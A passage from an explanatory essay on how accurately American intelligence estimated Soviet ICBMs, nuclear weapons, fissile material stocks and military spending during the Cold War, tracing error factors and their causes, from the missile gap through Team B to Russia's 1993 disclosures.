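Between 1954 and March 1957 the agencies estimated that the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) would be ready for use in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. In August 1957 the Soviets tested an ICBM, and in October they launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. By December the agencies expected the first missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959 and estimated that the Soviets could have 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The next year they pushed the dates back slightly, expecting up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959, 100 missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. Some officers at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, thought there might be as many as 1,000.

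In 1961 the Soviets had four.

Very little evidence supported the figure of 500. Kaplan writes that air force analysts had essentially taken the old bomber forecast, replaced bombers with ICBMs and kept the number. They used American data where they lacked Soviet data. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) says that predictions of Soviet factories reaching 500 missiles a year were based on the capacity of the US economy. It quotes the historian Lawrence Freedman's remark that analysts often settled doubtful points by "the American analogue".

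These forecasts were also estimates of what the Soviet Union could build. Such an estimate can be correct even if the rival decides to build less, but people read it as a prediction. Howard Stoertz, who reviewed the episode for the CIA in 1968, concluded in the agency's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) that the alarm came partly from public comparisons of estimated Soviet capabilities with planned American programmes. The United States planned to have 24 Atlas missiles ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. Those plans looked disastrous beside an estimated maximum Soviet force of 500, and the comparison helped to justify a large increase in American missile building.

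In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to do and no longer what they could do. Many senators suspected that the administration had changed the yardstick to get a more comfortable answer. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, insisted in a bad-tempered hearing that the agencies also had better evidence. Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, whose history of the dispute is also in Bird and Bird's collection, compare the new forecasts of February 1960 with the launchers that the Soviets turned out to have:

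| Date | NIE forecast | Error factor | Air force dissent | Error factor | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 9 | 35 | 9 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 35–50 | 185 | 46 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 7–9 | 385 | 10 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 4–5 | 640 | 7 | 91 |

Estimating what the Soviets intended to build, rather than what they could build, did not help much. The figures were lower than before, but the agencies still did not know what the Soviets intended. According to the CIA's later reconstruction, Soviet leaders decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which the Americans called the SS-6, and to wait for something better. The SS-6 was a good space rocket but a poor weapon, because its very cold liquid propellant could not stay in the missile for long and it needed an enormous amount of support equipment. The Soviets kept launching it, partly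 for space flights, and the analysts took the launches as a sign that they would deploy it widely.

### Evidence that something was missing

By August 1958 the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests, yet the Soviets were forecast to have 100 missiles within a year or two. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the Atlas missile, told Dulles that the count could not be right, because in his company's experience a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use. Lanphier was right that the count and the forecast were inconsistent, but he wrongly concluded that someone was hiding Soviet tests from Dulles. Over the following months Dulles and his staff came to accept that the forecast was wrong, though they had no new one to replace it.

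Soviet missile tests continued slowly. A panel of outside missile experts had expected 20 to 30 more between November 1958 and July 1959, but the Soviets had carried out only 15 by the time the panel met again in August. The panel dropped the idea of a crash programme and called the pace "deliberate", but it still thought that 400 to 500 missiles could be in place by late 1962. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, looked at what building such a force would require. Going by American experience, 500 ICBMs would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, and nobody had seen signs of such an effort.

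The air force concluded that the spies and spy planes had not found the missiles because they had been looking in the wrong places. It had a long list of suspected launch sites, and in the spring of 1960 a working group of several agencies reviewed about 95 of them. The group confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, and rated four others as possible and none as probable. At the Strategic Air Command, General George Keegan gave briefings on missiles that the Soviets had supposedly hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Photographs that showed no missiles could not disprove this theory, because its supporters could treat them as evidence that the missiles were well hidden. The air force also took a long pause in Soviet ICBM tests in 1958 and 1959 as a sign that the missile worked and was already going into service. The CIA, the army and the navy correctly thought that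 the pause meant trouble with the missile.

By August 1960 the agencies could not agree on a figure. For mid-1963 the air force expected 700 Soviet ICBMs, the CIA 400, and the army and navy 200. Each service's figure suited its budget. A large Soviet missile force was an argument for more American bombers and missiles, which belonged to the air force, and the army and navy competed with it for money. Kaplan says that few people at the CIA or in the air force took the low figure seriously, both because of this budget motive and because the head of naval intelligence had for years refused to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb. It is sensible to be suspicious of a convenient number, but here the suspicion led the CIA away from the most accurate estimate, which was still more than twice the true figure of 91.

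Public statements by the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made estimates harder because some were false and others were accurate. In February 1959 he claimed, as a bluff, that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and by June CIA analysts were treating this as fact. In January 1960 he announced that he would cut his armed forces by a third, from 3.6 million men. The current NIE put them at 4.3 million. Dulles ordered a review, the American services could not justify many of their own figures, and in May the agencies accepted that Khrushchev's number was "substantially correct".

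In February 1961, Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that produced the National Intelligence Estimates, drafted a note for Dulles about Soviet missile production and deployment. He wrote that the evidence was so thin that "we would prefer to pass over it completely" and give no numbers. The agencies gave numbers anyway because the ICBM was the greatest threat to the United States and military planners needed something to plan with.

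### How the gap closed

A photograph could prove that a launch site existed, but to settle the matter the agencies also had to show that there were no others, which meant searching everywhere a site could be. The analysts narrowed the search by assuming that the missiles were too big to move except by rail, so any sites would be near a railway line.

The U-2 took sharp pictures, but only of one strip of country at a time, and it flew 24 missions over the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy because the Soviets were protesting and he hoped for an arms agreement. On 1 May 1960 Gary Powers set out to photograph suspected launch sites at Plesetsk and Yurya in the north. He would probably have found second-generation missile sites under construction, but the Soviets shot him down before he reached them, and the flights over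 the Soviet Union ended.

In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite returned film that covered more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined. The pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, but more satellites followed and analysts learned to interpret the film. In December a satellite photographed Plesetsk, and by the summer of 1961 analysts had found that many of the suspected missile sites were either not missile sites or still in an early stage of construction.

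Another clue came from an explosion at the Tyuratam test range in October 1960. Moscow Radio reported that Marshal Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash. Analysts already knew that something odd had happened at Tyuratam, and they found that an unusual number of aircraft had flown there straight afterwards and that all testing had stopped for three months. They gradually pieced together that a missile had exploded, killing Nedelin and many others. It was a new type, the SS-7, whose fuel could be stored, which gave the Soviets a good reason to build few of the old type.

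Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, offered his services to the CIA and the British. At his first meetings with them, in April 1961, he called the missile gap a hoax and said Khrushchev wanted to appear to have a huge ICBM force when he had almost nothing. He also warned that the Soviets would eventually have a great many missiles because the whole economy was working towards it. He was right on both points, though the agencies were slow to take in the second.

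One spy's word was not enough to overturn four years of estimates, and in June 1961 the NIE still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers. The air force estimated at least 120, and the army and navy "a few". That summer satellites identified two more missile complexes, both only just being built. On 21 September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers and said they expected little increase in the coming months. This was still several times the true number of four, but the error no longer mattered because four launchers and 25 posed much the same threat. The air force continued to dissent. In June it had predicted up to 1,450 Soviet ICBMs by 1966, a number the Soviets did not reach until 1971.

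### The British estimates

From 1957 to 1961, British estimates of Soviet ICBMs were more accurate than American ones, although analysts in both countries had very similar, and perhaps the same, raw intelligence. Scarce evidence therefore cannot explain the whole American error. A good part of it must have come from what American analysts assumed about Soviet aims and industry.

British estimates of Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could hit London but not Washington, were relatively poor for most of the period, so the British were not simply better at estimating Soviet forces. This is a little surprising, since those missiles threatened Britain. British and American analysts made different assumptions, and both were slow to give them up.

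The Americans also got these missiles wrong. In 1960 they estimated that the Soviets needed 250 launchers for them and would stop there. They raised the figure to between 350 and 450 in September 1961, when they finally got the ICBMs about right, and to between 550 and 650 in July 1962. The force peaked at 709 in 1964, so the 1960 estimate had an error factor of 0.35. The agencies did not forecast the peak correctly until March 1963, when about 600 launchers were complete and 75 more were under construction. Later that year they still admitted "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale" for so many weapons aimed at Europe and Asia.

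### The underestimates of the 1960s

Satellites let the agencies count existing Soviet ICBMs. The Soviets put most of their new missiles in silos, which took a long time to dig and were visible from space throughout. An estimate published by the U.S. State Department gives 205 to 235 launchers for mid-1964 and 250 to 350 for mid-1965. Garthoff puts the actual number at 209 from 1963 to 1965, so the 1965 estimate was, if anything, too high.

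Then the force grew from 224 ICBMs in 1965 to 1,440 in 1970, which means that it doubled about every 22 months. Garthoff's count of operational launchers for mid-1970 is slightly lower, at 1,371. The agencies had seen none of this coming:

| Date of NIE | Forecast | Actual launchers | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 | 0.47–0.82 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 | 0.29–0.51 |
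| October 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 | 0.36–0.58 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 | 0.50–0.75 |

In every row the true figure lies above the top of the range. The error in the last row might well have been larger if SALT I, the first arms control agreement between the two countries, had not frozen the Soviet force in 1972. The air force's estimates had been on the high side for years, and in 1964 it again gave the highest forecast, but even that was only 600 to 900.

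Overcorrection after the embarrassment of the missile gap may have played some part in these underestimates. Garthoff points to the agencies' assumption that the Soviets wanted "a satisfactory deterrent", meaning enough missiles to make an attack on them suicidal. A few hundred well-protected missiles would have been enough for that. In 1964 the agencies wrote, without dissent, that they did not believe the Soviets would try to match the number of American missiles and bombers. Yet the United States was also concerned mainly with deterrence and had decided to build more than 1,000 ICBMs. Garthoff finds it hard to understand why the analysts did not expect the Soviets to want the same, if only to look equal.

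A bit more mirror imaging would have helped here, though it usually gets the blame for Cold War errors and deserves it in the case of the tankers. Soviet politics had also changed. Khrushchev had kept military spending fairly stable by cutting conventional forces to pay for missiles, but the men who overthrew him in October 1964 expanded both. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* says in its introduction that the estimators failed to see what sacrifices the new leaders would make to match or exceed the Americans.

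The same editors note that the agencies now underestimated Soviet launchers by about as many as they had overestimated them before, but that this was a far smaller share of the force. The earlier prediction of up to 500 ICBMs, when there were four, was too high by as many as 496, and the 1964 forecast for 1970 was too low by between 671 and 971. The first error factor is as high as 125. The second is at worst 0.29, which means the actual force was about three and a half times the low end of the forecast.

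As the Soviet missile force grew, the agencies raised their forecasts every year or so, but each new forecast was still too low. By 1969 they had accepted that the Soviets wanted at least rough equality with the United States. In 1970 they projected three possible forces, ranging from 1,350 to 2,100 missiles. The true figure of 1,601 fell within that range, but Garthoff considers the range too broad to have been of much use.

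### Wohlstetter and his critics

In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared the forecasts that defence secretaries had given Congress in the 1960s with the forces the Soviets later deployed, and found that the forecasts had mostly been too low. Many critics of the arms race believed that American officials habitually exaggerated the Soviet threat and then built weapons to meet the exaggeration. If Wohlstetter was right, overestimates could not have been driving the arms race in those years.

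Wohlstetter had some experience of the opposite error. In the 1950s he had worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that the air force funded, and in 1959 he published an influential article arguing that a surprise attack could destroy most of the American bomber force on the ground. According to Kaplan, RAND analysts tried to allow for uncertainty in such studies by testing their conclusions with 250 and even 150 Soviet ICBMs, as well as the 500 in the forecasts they had seen. But after 1958 they saw only the air force's figures and did not know that some agencies expected as few as 50. Their lowest figure was still nearly forty times the number the Soviets had in 1961.

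The Soviets exceeded the "worst case", the highest possibility described, in all four ICBM forecasts in the table above. A reply to Wohlstetter in The New York Review of Books claimed that the government's experts had usually overestimated the danger and that the Soviet threat had very rarely exceeded their worst case, but the second claim is wrong for ICBMs in the 1960s.

Wohlstetter had a good case about ICBMs in the 1960s, but his critics' reply holds up better for other weapons and other years. It was right that the agencies overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s. In the late 1960s, while they were underestimating ICBMs, the agencies forecast up to 7,000 launchers for anti-missile interceptors. The Soviets never had more than the single site around Moscow, which a treaty later limited to 100 launchers. In 1972 the agencies predicted a new heavy bomber for 1978, and it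 arrived in 1988. For every year from 1974 to 1986, they overestimated how fast the Soviets would modernise their long-range forces.

The comparison also depended on what was counted. The United States stopped adding launchers in 1967 because it had found that putting several warheads on each missile was a better way to increase its force. The Soviets passed the Americans in ICBM launchers in 1969 and in all long-range missiles and bombers together in 1973, but they were falling further behind in warheads. As late as 1980, the United States had 9,200 warheads and the Soviet Union had 6,000.

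### Team B

The underestimates affected American politics for years. By the mid-1970s several hard-line members of the president's intelligence advisory board thought the NIEs understated the Soviet threat, and they proposed that outsiders with a darker view of the Soviet Union write a rival estimate from the same secret data. William Colby, then director of the CIA, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. The main panel, under the historian Richard Pipes, dealt with Soviet aims, and two smaller ones dealt with missile accuracy and air defence. Together they are known as Team B.

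The panel on Soviet aims concluded that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, and that it might expect to be strong enough for "direct military challenges" to the West within ten years. Its general argument leaked to the press almost at once.

Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat and with exposing faults in the agency's work, such as mirror imaging, rivalry between agencies and looking at each weapon in isolation. This defense has some merit, because the estimators of the 1960s assumed that Soviet leaders shared the American idea of how much deterrence was enough, and their estimates were wrong by a factor of two or three.

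With hindsight, Garthoff judges that virtually all of Team B's specific criticisms were wrong, and that the errors always overstated the danger. Team B predicted 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, when the Soviets had 235, and overestimated their range. It expected a mobile anti-missile system that never appeared. It worried that intelligence had found no trace of a Soviet programme to detect submarines without sound, much as the air force had once worried about missiles that nobody could find. It also argued that the civilian economy did not limit the Soviet build-up, just after Soviet leaders had slowed the growth of military spending.

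The accuracy of Soviet missiles mattered most of all, since it determined whether they could destroy American missiles in their silos. The usual measure is the radius of the circle around the target within which half of the warheads land, so a smaller figure means a more dangerous missile. For decades nobody in the West could check the American estimates. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, compared them with Soviet test results and planning figures in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet arms official:

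| Missiles with several warheads | American estimate | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| First versions, in service from 1974 | 470 m, then about 400 m after Team B | 650–700 m |
| Improved versions, in tests from October 1977 | 220–280 m | 350–400 m |

The agencies had overestimated the accuracy of the first missiles even before Team B existed, and after 1976 their estimates were further off. Podvig considers that revision minor. The larger mistake came when the Soviets tested their improved missiles in late 1977, and the Americans took them for a more advanced generation that they had not expected until the early 1980s. Garthoff blames Team B less and attributes the whole change to the tests, which went better than the analysts had expected. The Soviets did not deploy a missile with an accuracy of 220 metres until 1988.

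An error of this size has a large effect against a hardened silo. Suppose that a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within a distance R, and that the misses scatter evenly around the target. If C is the accuracy in the table, the chance that the silo survives one warhead is

0.5^((R/C)²)

In 1981 the American agencies estimated that two warheads per silo would destroy 75 to 80% of the Minuteman missiles, the main American ICBMs. Raising C from 250 to 375 metres multiplies the exponent by (250/375)², or 0.44, so the share that survives rises from 20 to 25% to about half (0.2^0.44 to 0.25^0.44). This is only a rough check that leaves out unreliable missiles and any error in the size of the warheads.

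The warhead estimates were also too high. Podvig cites projections of as many as 14,000 warheads on Soviet ICBMs by the mid-1980s, while Soviet records imply roughly 6,400 in 1985. Together these estimates supported the idea of a "window of vulnerability", a period in the early and mid-1980s when the Soviets could threaten to wipe out American ICBMs in a first strike. In 1978 the agencies projected that by 1988 no more than about 17 of 1,000 American silos would survive such an attack.

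American analysts revised the accuracy figures in the National Intelligence Estimate they issued in early 1984, and in the next one they postponed the danger date by ten years, to the early 1990s. The new date was a good estimate. Podvig recalculated the threat from the actual accuracy, warheads and numbers of Soviet missiles, and found that by 1991 the Soviet Union had barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier.

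## Soviet nuclear weapons and bomb material

Satellites could photograph Soviet missile silos but could not show how much plutonium and enriched uranium the Soviet Union had. Every nuclear weapon needs at least a few kilograms of one or the other. A country makes this material in a few guarded plants, stores it indoors and can still use it decades later, so outsiders had to estimate the Soviet stock by working out how much each plant had made in every year since it opened. AI chips pose a similar problem, except that they go out of date much faster.

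### When the first bomb would come

Before there was a Soviet stockpile to estimate, American analysts tried to forecast when the Soviets would have their first bomb. The Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), which became part of the CIA in 1947, made these forecasts. In October 1946 ORE expected a first bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 it doubted that the Soviets could build one before 1953. In July 1948 it gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible date. It repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviets tested a bomb.

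In July 1948, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) expected the first Soviet nuclear test in five years, but it came in 14 months. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, points out that the forecasts became more precise but less accurate as analysts refined them. ORE repeated the 1953 date on 20 September 1949, according to Burr's (2009) collection of declassified papers on the test. By then, an American weather plane had already flown through the test's radioactive debris.

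Leslie Groves, who had run the American wartime bomb programme, predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years to build a bomb. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, traces this figure to the industrialists who had built Groves's plants. An official at the chemical company DuPont told him that Soviet workers at an ammonia plant in Moscow had let the machines "pound" themselves "to death". A vice president of Union Carbide thought the Soviets would need ten years for a uranium plant like the American one, including five to develop its porous barriers. The president of DuPont came closest, saying that a plutonium plant would take the Soviets at least four or five years if they already had the basic plans. Soviet spies had supplied much of that information, and the Soviets tested a bomb four years later.

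ORE had a better reason than Groves for its late date. The United States and Britain had bought up nearly all the world's rich uranium ore, some of which was half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2%. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had about 500 tons of uranium oxide on hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground.

But evidence against this came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 an engineer there reported that the works had begun making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from its ore. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Analysts calculated that with this much calcium the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. At that rate the estimated reserves would have run out in less than four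 years.

Analysts gave more weight to the known uranium ore than to the calcium evidence. In June 1947 they wrote that the calcium suggested two plutonium reactors, but that the known ore could not support a project of that size. In July a source at Bitterfeld supplied shipping papers for three rail cars of calcium, bound for a uranium works near Moscow run by German scientists. Later that year CIA tests confirmed that the calcium was suitable for making uranium. Yet by the end of the year, the forecast date for a Soviet bomb had moved later. The Soviets had found usable uranium in the Urals, but no one in the West knew of it.

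Analysts also tracked the wrong material for a while. A reactor that makes plutonium from ordinary uranium needs either heavy water or very pure graphite. The CIA knew that the Soviets could produce heavy water on a large scale, but the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* notes that the CIA did not know they had chosen graphite, which was quicker.

Houghton's article blames the failure on mirror imaging, and Steury likewise thinks that ORE relied too heavily on the American timetable, which made no allowance for spies, captured German scientists or the knowledge that a bomb would work. Burr says spying saved the Soviets a year or two, so it accounts for at most about half of the error of nearly four years. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton's later book puts more weight on organisation, since atomic intelligence was no longer under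 one person's control after the war. That may have mattered, but the calcium reports did reach the analysts, who set them aside because they were too sure of another number.

### The first stockpile

Within a year the agencies were overestimating the Soviet arsenal instead. In August 1950 a CIA memorandum credited the Soviets with 25 bombs that they could use against the United States, but Garthoff notes that they had no stockpile of ready weapons that year. We can't calculate an error factor because the true number was zero.

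Forecasts of the stockpile were also too high. In April 1950 the agencies expected 200 Soviet bombs by mid-1954, and in November they raised the figure to 245. According to Burr, the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. American officials used the forecast of 200 in NSC 68, the 1950 policy paper that called for a huge increase in military spending, which therefore treated 1954 as the year of greatest danger.

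By the mid-1950s the agencies were again underestimating how much uranium the Soviets had and how much of it they were enriching, so their errors had changed direction twice in about ten years.

### Estimating plutonium

To estimate the number of Soviet bombs from the amount of material, analysts needed to know how much material each bomb used. They learned this mainly from the debris of Soviet tests, which planes and ground stations collected from the air. Most of this evidence disappeared after the two countries agreed in 1963 to stop testing above ground. In 1965, American estimates of Soviet weapon technology were still based almost entirely on tests up to 1962.

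The amount of material was harder. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a country makes it by putting uranium in a reactor. Some uranium-235 atoms split, which releases heat and neutrons, and some of the neutrons turn the much more common uranium-238 into plutonium. The heat and the plutonium rise together. A reactor that gives off 1,000 megawatts of heat for a day splits about a kilogram of uranium-235 and makes about 0.9 kilograms of plutonium, so

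plutonium in kilograms ≈ 0.9 × average heat in thousands of megawatts × days of operation

By this rule, the reactors inferred from the Bitterfeld calcium, with a combined 500 megawatts, would have made about 160 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about 20 early bombs at 8 kilograms each. Albright, Levi and von Hippel (1985), in *Stopping the Production of Fissile Materials for Weapons*, used the same rule and the published heat output of American reactors to estimate that the American weapons stock contained about 100 tonnes of plutonium.

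The Soviets published no such figures, but a reactor's heat is difficult to hide. In November 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, wrote that steam from cooling towers would give away the planned site of the first plutonium plant. He urged moving the plant to Lake Kyzyltash in the Urals, where lake water could cool the reactor. To the objection that pilots could navigate by the lake, he replied that the area had many lakes of similar shape. Bukharin quotes the letter in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*. Heat-sensitive cameras later made lake cooling less useful for concealment, because they can detect the warm water a reactor discharges.

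Extracting plutonium from spent fuel also leaves a trace in the air, because cutting up and dissolving the fuel releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas with a half-life of 10.8 years. Schoeppner (2018), in *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*, explains that krypton hardly reacts with anything, so filters do not stop it and rain does not wash it out. It spreads through the atmosphere and stays there for years, so a sample taken far from the plant still contains evidence of the extraction.

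In 1949 the Americans released radioactive gases from their plutonium plant at Hanford to see how well they could detect them. British Canberra bombers then flew over the Soviet Union with compressors in the bomb bay and brought back bottles of air. They flew above 6 kilometres because gas takes about a week to rise that high. By then it is well mixed, so one recent release does not distort the sample. The programme ended in 1958, when the American and British governments concluded that the Soviets had enough weapons for almost any war plan.

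In the 1980s Albright and colleagues could do a similar calculation from published measurements:

Soviet plutonium = (all krypton-85 released − krypton-85 from weapon tests − krypton-85 from other countries' plants) ÷ krypton-85 released per kilogram of plutonium

By this estimate, corrected for radioactive decay, the Soviet Union had released about as much krypton-85 as the United States by the end of 1984. If most of the Soviet krypton-85 came from making weapons, the Soviets had roughly as much plutonium as the Americans, or about 100 tonnes.

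This calculation can go wrong in two ways. The Soviet figure is what remains after the subtractions, so errors in the other terms can become proportionally larger. If the Soviet share is 40% of the total, a 5% error in the total becomes a 12.5% error in the Soviet figure. The last term in the formula can also be wrong, because the ratio of krypton to plutonium depends on the fuel. Fuel from a plutonium reactor may contain 14 to 17 terabecquerels (trillions of decays per second) of krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium, but fuel from a power station contains at least 32 when it leaves the reactor. The Soviets had been separating plutonium from power-station fuel since 1977. If a fifth of their krypton had come from that fuel, the estimate of 100 tonnes of weapon plutonium should have been 80.

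These errors are tens of per cent, but the method has the great advantage of covering undiscovered plants. It worked best while only a few countries were separating plutonium. Today the gas from decades of civilian plants would mask the emissions of a small secret one.

### Why enriched uranium was harder

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and American weapon-grade uranium contains more than 90%. In the 1950s both countries raised the share by gaseous diffusion, which means pumping a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers that let the lighter atoms through slightly faster. This does not produce much of a telltale gas, but it takes enormous amounts of electricity. Analysts therefore started from the power supply, as analysts of data centres do now:

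weapon-grade uranium = electricity used × enrichment work per unit of electricity ÷ enrichment work per kilogram

The CIA used a published photograph to work out how much electricity went to the Soviet atomic plants. Charles Reeves, who had once controlled Boston's electricity supply, noticed the picture in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* in August 1958. It showed the control room of the Urals power grid. Lowenhaupt describes the analysis in *The Decryption of a Picture*. *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR*, a CIA study of early satellite pictures, estimated the region's capacity at about 6,500 megawatts, with another 3,500 to 4,000 planned or under construction.

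U-2 photographs of the plants helped less than the CIA had hoped. *Mission to Birch Woods* recounts that the Soviets had been unable to copy the American plants and had designed their own, so experts needed months to understand the photographs.

By 1965 the Americans had found every Soviet plant that made bomb material and had reasonably accurate figures for the diffusion plants' power consumption. They still did not know how efficiently the plants used that power, and satellites could not measure it. A plant twice as efficient as the analysts assumed would have produced twice as much as they estimated.

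Soviet enrichment became far more efficient with the adoption of centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning the gas and need much less electricity than diffusion. The Soviets opened a pilot centrifuge plant in 1957 and had a full industrial plant running in the Urals by 1964. In July 1964, American intelligence judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that significant production by centrifuge was unlikely, citing the size of the diffusion plants. Five years later, to judge from the summary in Nonpro Archive's *Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), American analysts knew of Soviet experiments with centrifuges but could only speculate about them.

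The Soviets tried to keep their centrifuges secret. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on them, patented the design in the West after he went home. Soviet officials considered this theft but decided not to protest, because a protest would have revealed that they were using the machines themselves. Albright and colleagues wrote in 1985 that a determined intelligence effort would probably detect a secret centrifuge plant from the work of making and installing some 100,000 machines. By then the Soviets had been running such a plant for over twenty years inside a known uranium complex, where it was much easier to hide than at a new site.

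The early estimates look low in hindsight, though it is hard to say by how much. A declassified American estimate, summarised in Nonpro Archive's *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), put Soviet production of weapon-grade uranium at 76 tonnes by mid-1961 and projected 285 tonnes by mid-1966. Outsiders without access to secrets had less information. Albright and colleagues could estimate that the United States had made up to 750 tonnes because the American government published how much enrichment work its plants did each year, but they found no public clue to the Soviet figure.

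### What Russia disclosed

In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, said that the Soviet arsenal had peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986 and that the stock of highly enriched uranium was more than 1,200 tonnes. The warhead figure was 12,000 higher than generally believed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought*, and the uranium figure was more than double the earlier estimates. The error factors were therefore about 0.73 for warheads and less than 0.5 for uranium. The United States had recently agreed to buy 500 tonnes of the uranium, apparently thinking this was most of the stock, but it was at most about 40%.

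These factors are based on public estimates, and the secret estimates may have been closer. The disclosures are also uncertain. They came from one official, whose figures nobody abroad could check, and he had a motive to report a large stock of uranium because the Americans were considering buying more. Even inside the plants, few people knew the totals. A former chief engineer at the first plutonium complex recalled that only the director knew the production plans and that there was only one copy of each document.

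The uranium figure has held up fairly well. Researchers outside the government have since reconstructed the output of the Soviet enrichment plants from the dates each one opened and got new equipment. They estimate that about 264 million units of enrichment work were available for weapon-grade uranium. Each kilogram takes roughly 200 units, which gives about 1,300 tonnes. Some of that went into tests and reactors, so a stock of a little over 1,200 tonnes is plausible.

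The number of warheads is less certain. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) gave the 1986 peak as just over 40,700, about a tenth below Mikhailov's figure. Part of the gap could come from whether each count includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. If 40,700 is correct, the error factor for the earlier public estimates rises from 0.73 to 0.81, so they were too low either way.

### Do agencies usually guess low?

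The researcher Alex Bollfrass, writing on the political science site Good Authority, reports that intelligence agencies tend to underestimate nuclear programmes in general. He compared American, British, West German and East German intelligence during the Cold War and found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. The main exception was Iraq in 2003, when American agencies overestimated the country's weapons programme and the United States went to war.

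Bollfrass also found that American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while those of the continental agencies were right only half the time. If the ten-to-one ratio of underestimates to overestimates holds for the Americans and the British separately, fewer than one in a hundred of their estimates was too high. The article does not give the number of estimates he scored or his scoring method, so it is hard to know how reliable the ratio is.

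*Misunderestimation* (2006), by contrast, reports that the United States overestimated nuclear programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right, mainly because of the policies of the day. The conference paper covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons.

A third study has an explicit scoring rule. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* covers 199 forecasts in NIEs from 1957 to 1966 about whether particular countries would pursue nuclear weapons. A forecast counts as correct if it gave odds above 50% and the thing happened in the stated time, or odds below 50% and it did not. Another 54 forecasts were too vague to score because they used words such as "could" or "might". The appendix gives the share of correct forecasts, from which the number of errors follows:

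| Period | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 18 of 32 forecasts that a country would | 4 of 11 forecasts that it would not |
| 1960–66 | 8 of 51 | 13 of 105 |

Most of the errors were false alarms in the 1950s and misses in the 1960s. This agrees with Bollfrass about the direction after 1960, but 13 to 8 is a much smaller imbalance than ten to one. The three studies also count different things. Bollfrass measured how well agencies tracked a programme's progress, not how well they judged a country's intentions. An agency can correctly foresee that a country wants a bomb and still be wrong by years about when it will have one, as ORE was.

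Better satellites do not seem to explain why the forecasts improved around 1960. The new Corona cameras pointed mostly at countries such as China, India and Israel, while the forecasts improved most for West Germany, Japan and other American allies.

Bollfrass also found that estimates were less accurate for larger and more complex programmes, even when agencies had collected more information about them, and more accurate where international inspectors visited civilian plants. Programmes that relied heavily on imports were harder to judge, which surprised him because other governments can watch goods cross borders. British and American intelligence were watching Abdul Qadeer Khan when he began buying parts for Pakistan's uranium plant, but they still underestimated how far Pakistan had got.

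## Soviet military spending

By the 1970s the CIA could count most Soviet missiles, ships and aircraft fairly well. To compare whole military efforts, it needed a common unit for things as different as submarines and infantry divisions. It used money, reasoning that prices generally reflect quality as well as quantity. The conversion into money turned out to be less reliable than the counts. In 1976 the agency roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defence, while its count of Soviet weapons hardly changed.

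### The building-block method

The Soviet government published one figure for defence spending a year, which stayed between 17 and 18 billion roubles through the 1970s. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence*, calls this figure "a transparent lie". In 1980 the published figure came to 2.8% of gross national product.

The CIA ignored this figure and made its own estimate. Analysts listed the physical components of the Soviet forces in a given year, such as soldiers, tanks and aircraft, estimated what each would cost in the United States, and added up the results. For the rouble total, they used Soviet prices where they knew them. Otherwise, they multiplied the dollar cost by an estimated number of roubles per dollar for that kind of product.

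dollar total = sum of (number of each item × its American price)

rouble total = sum of (number of each item × its known or estimated rouble price)

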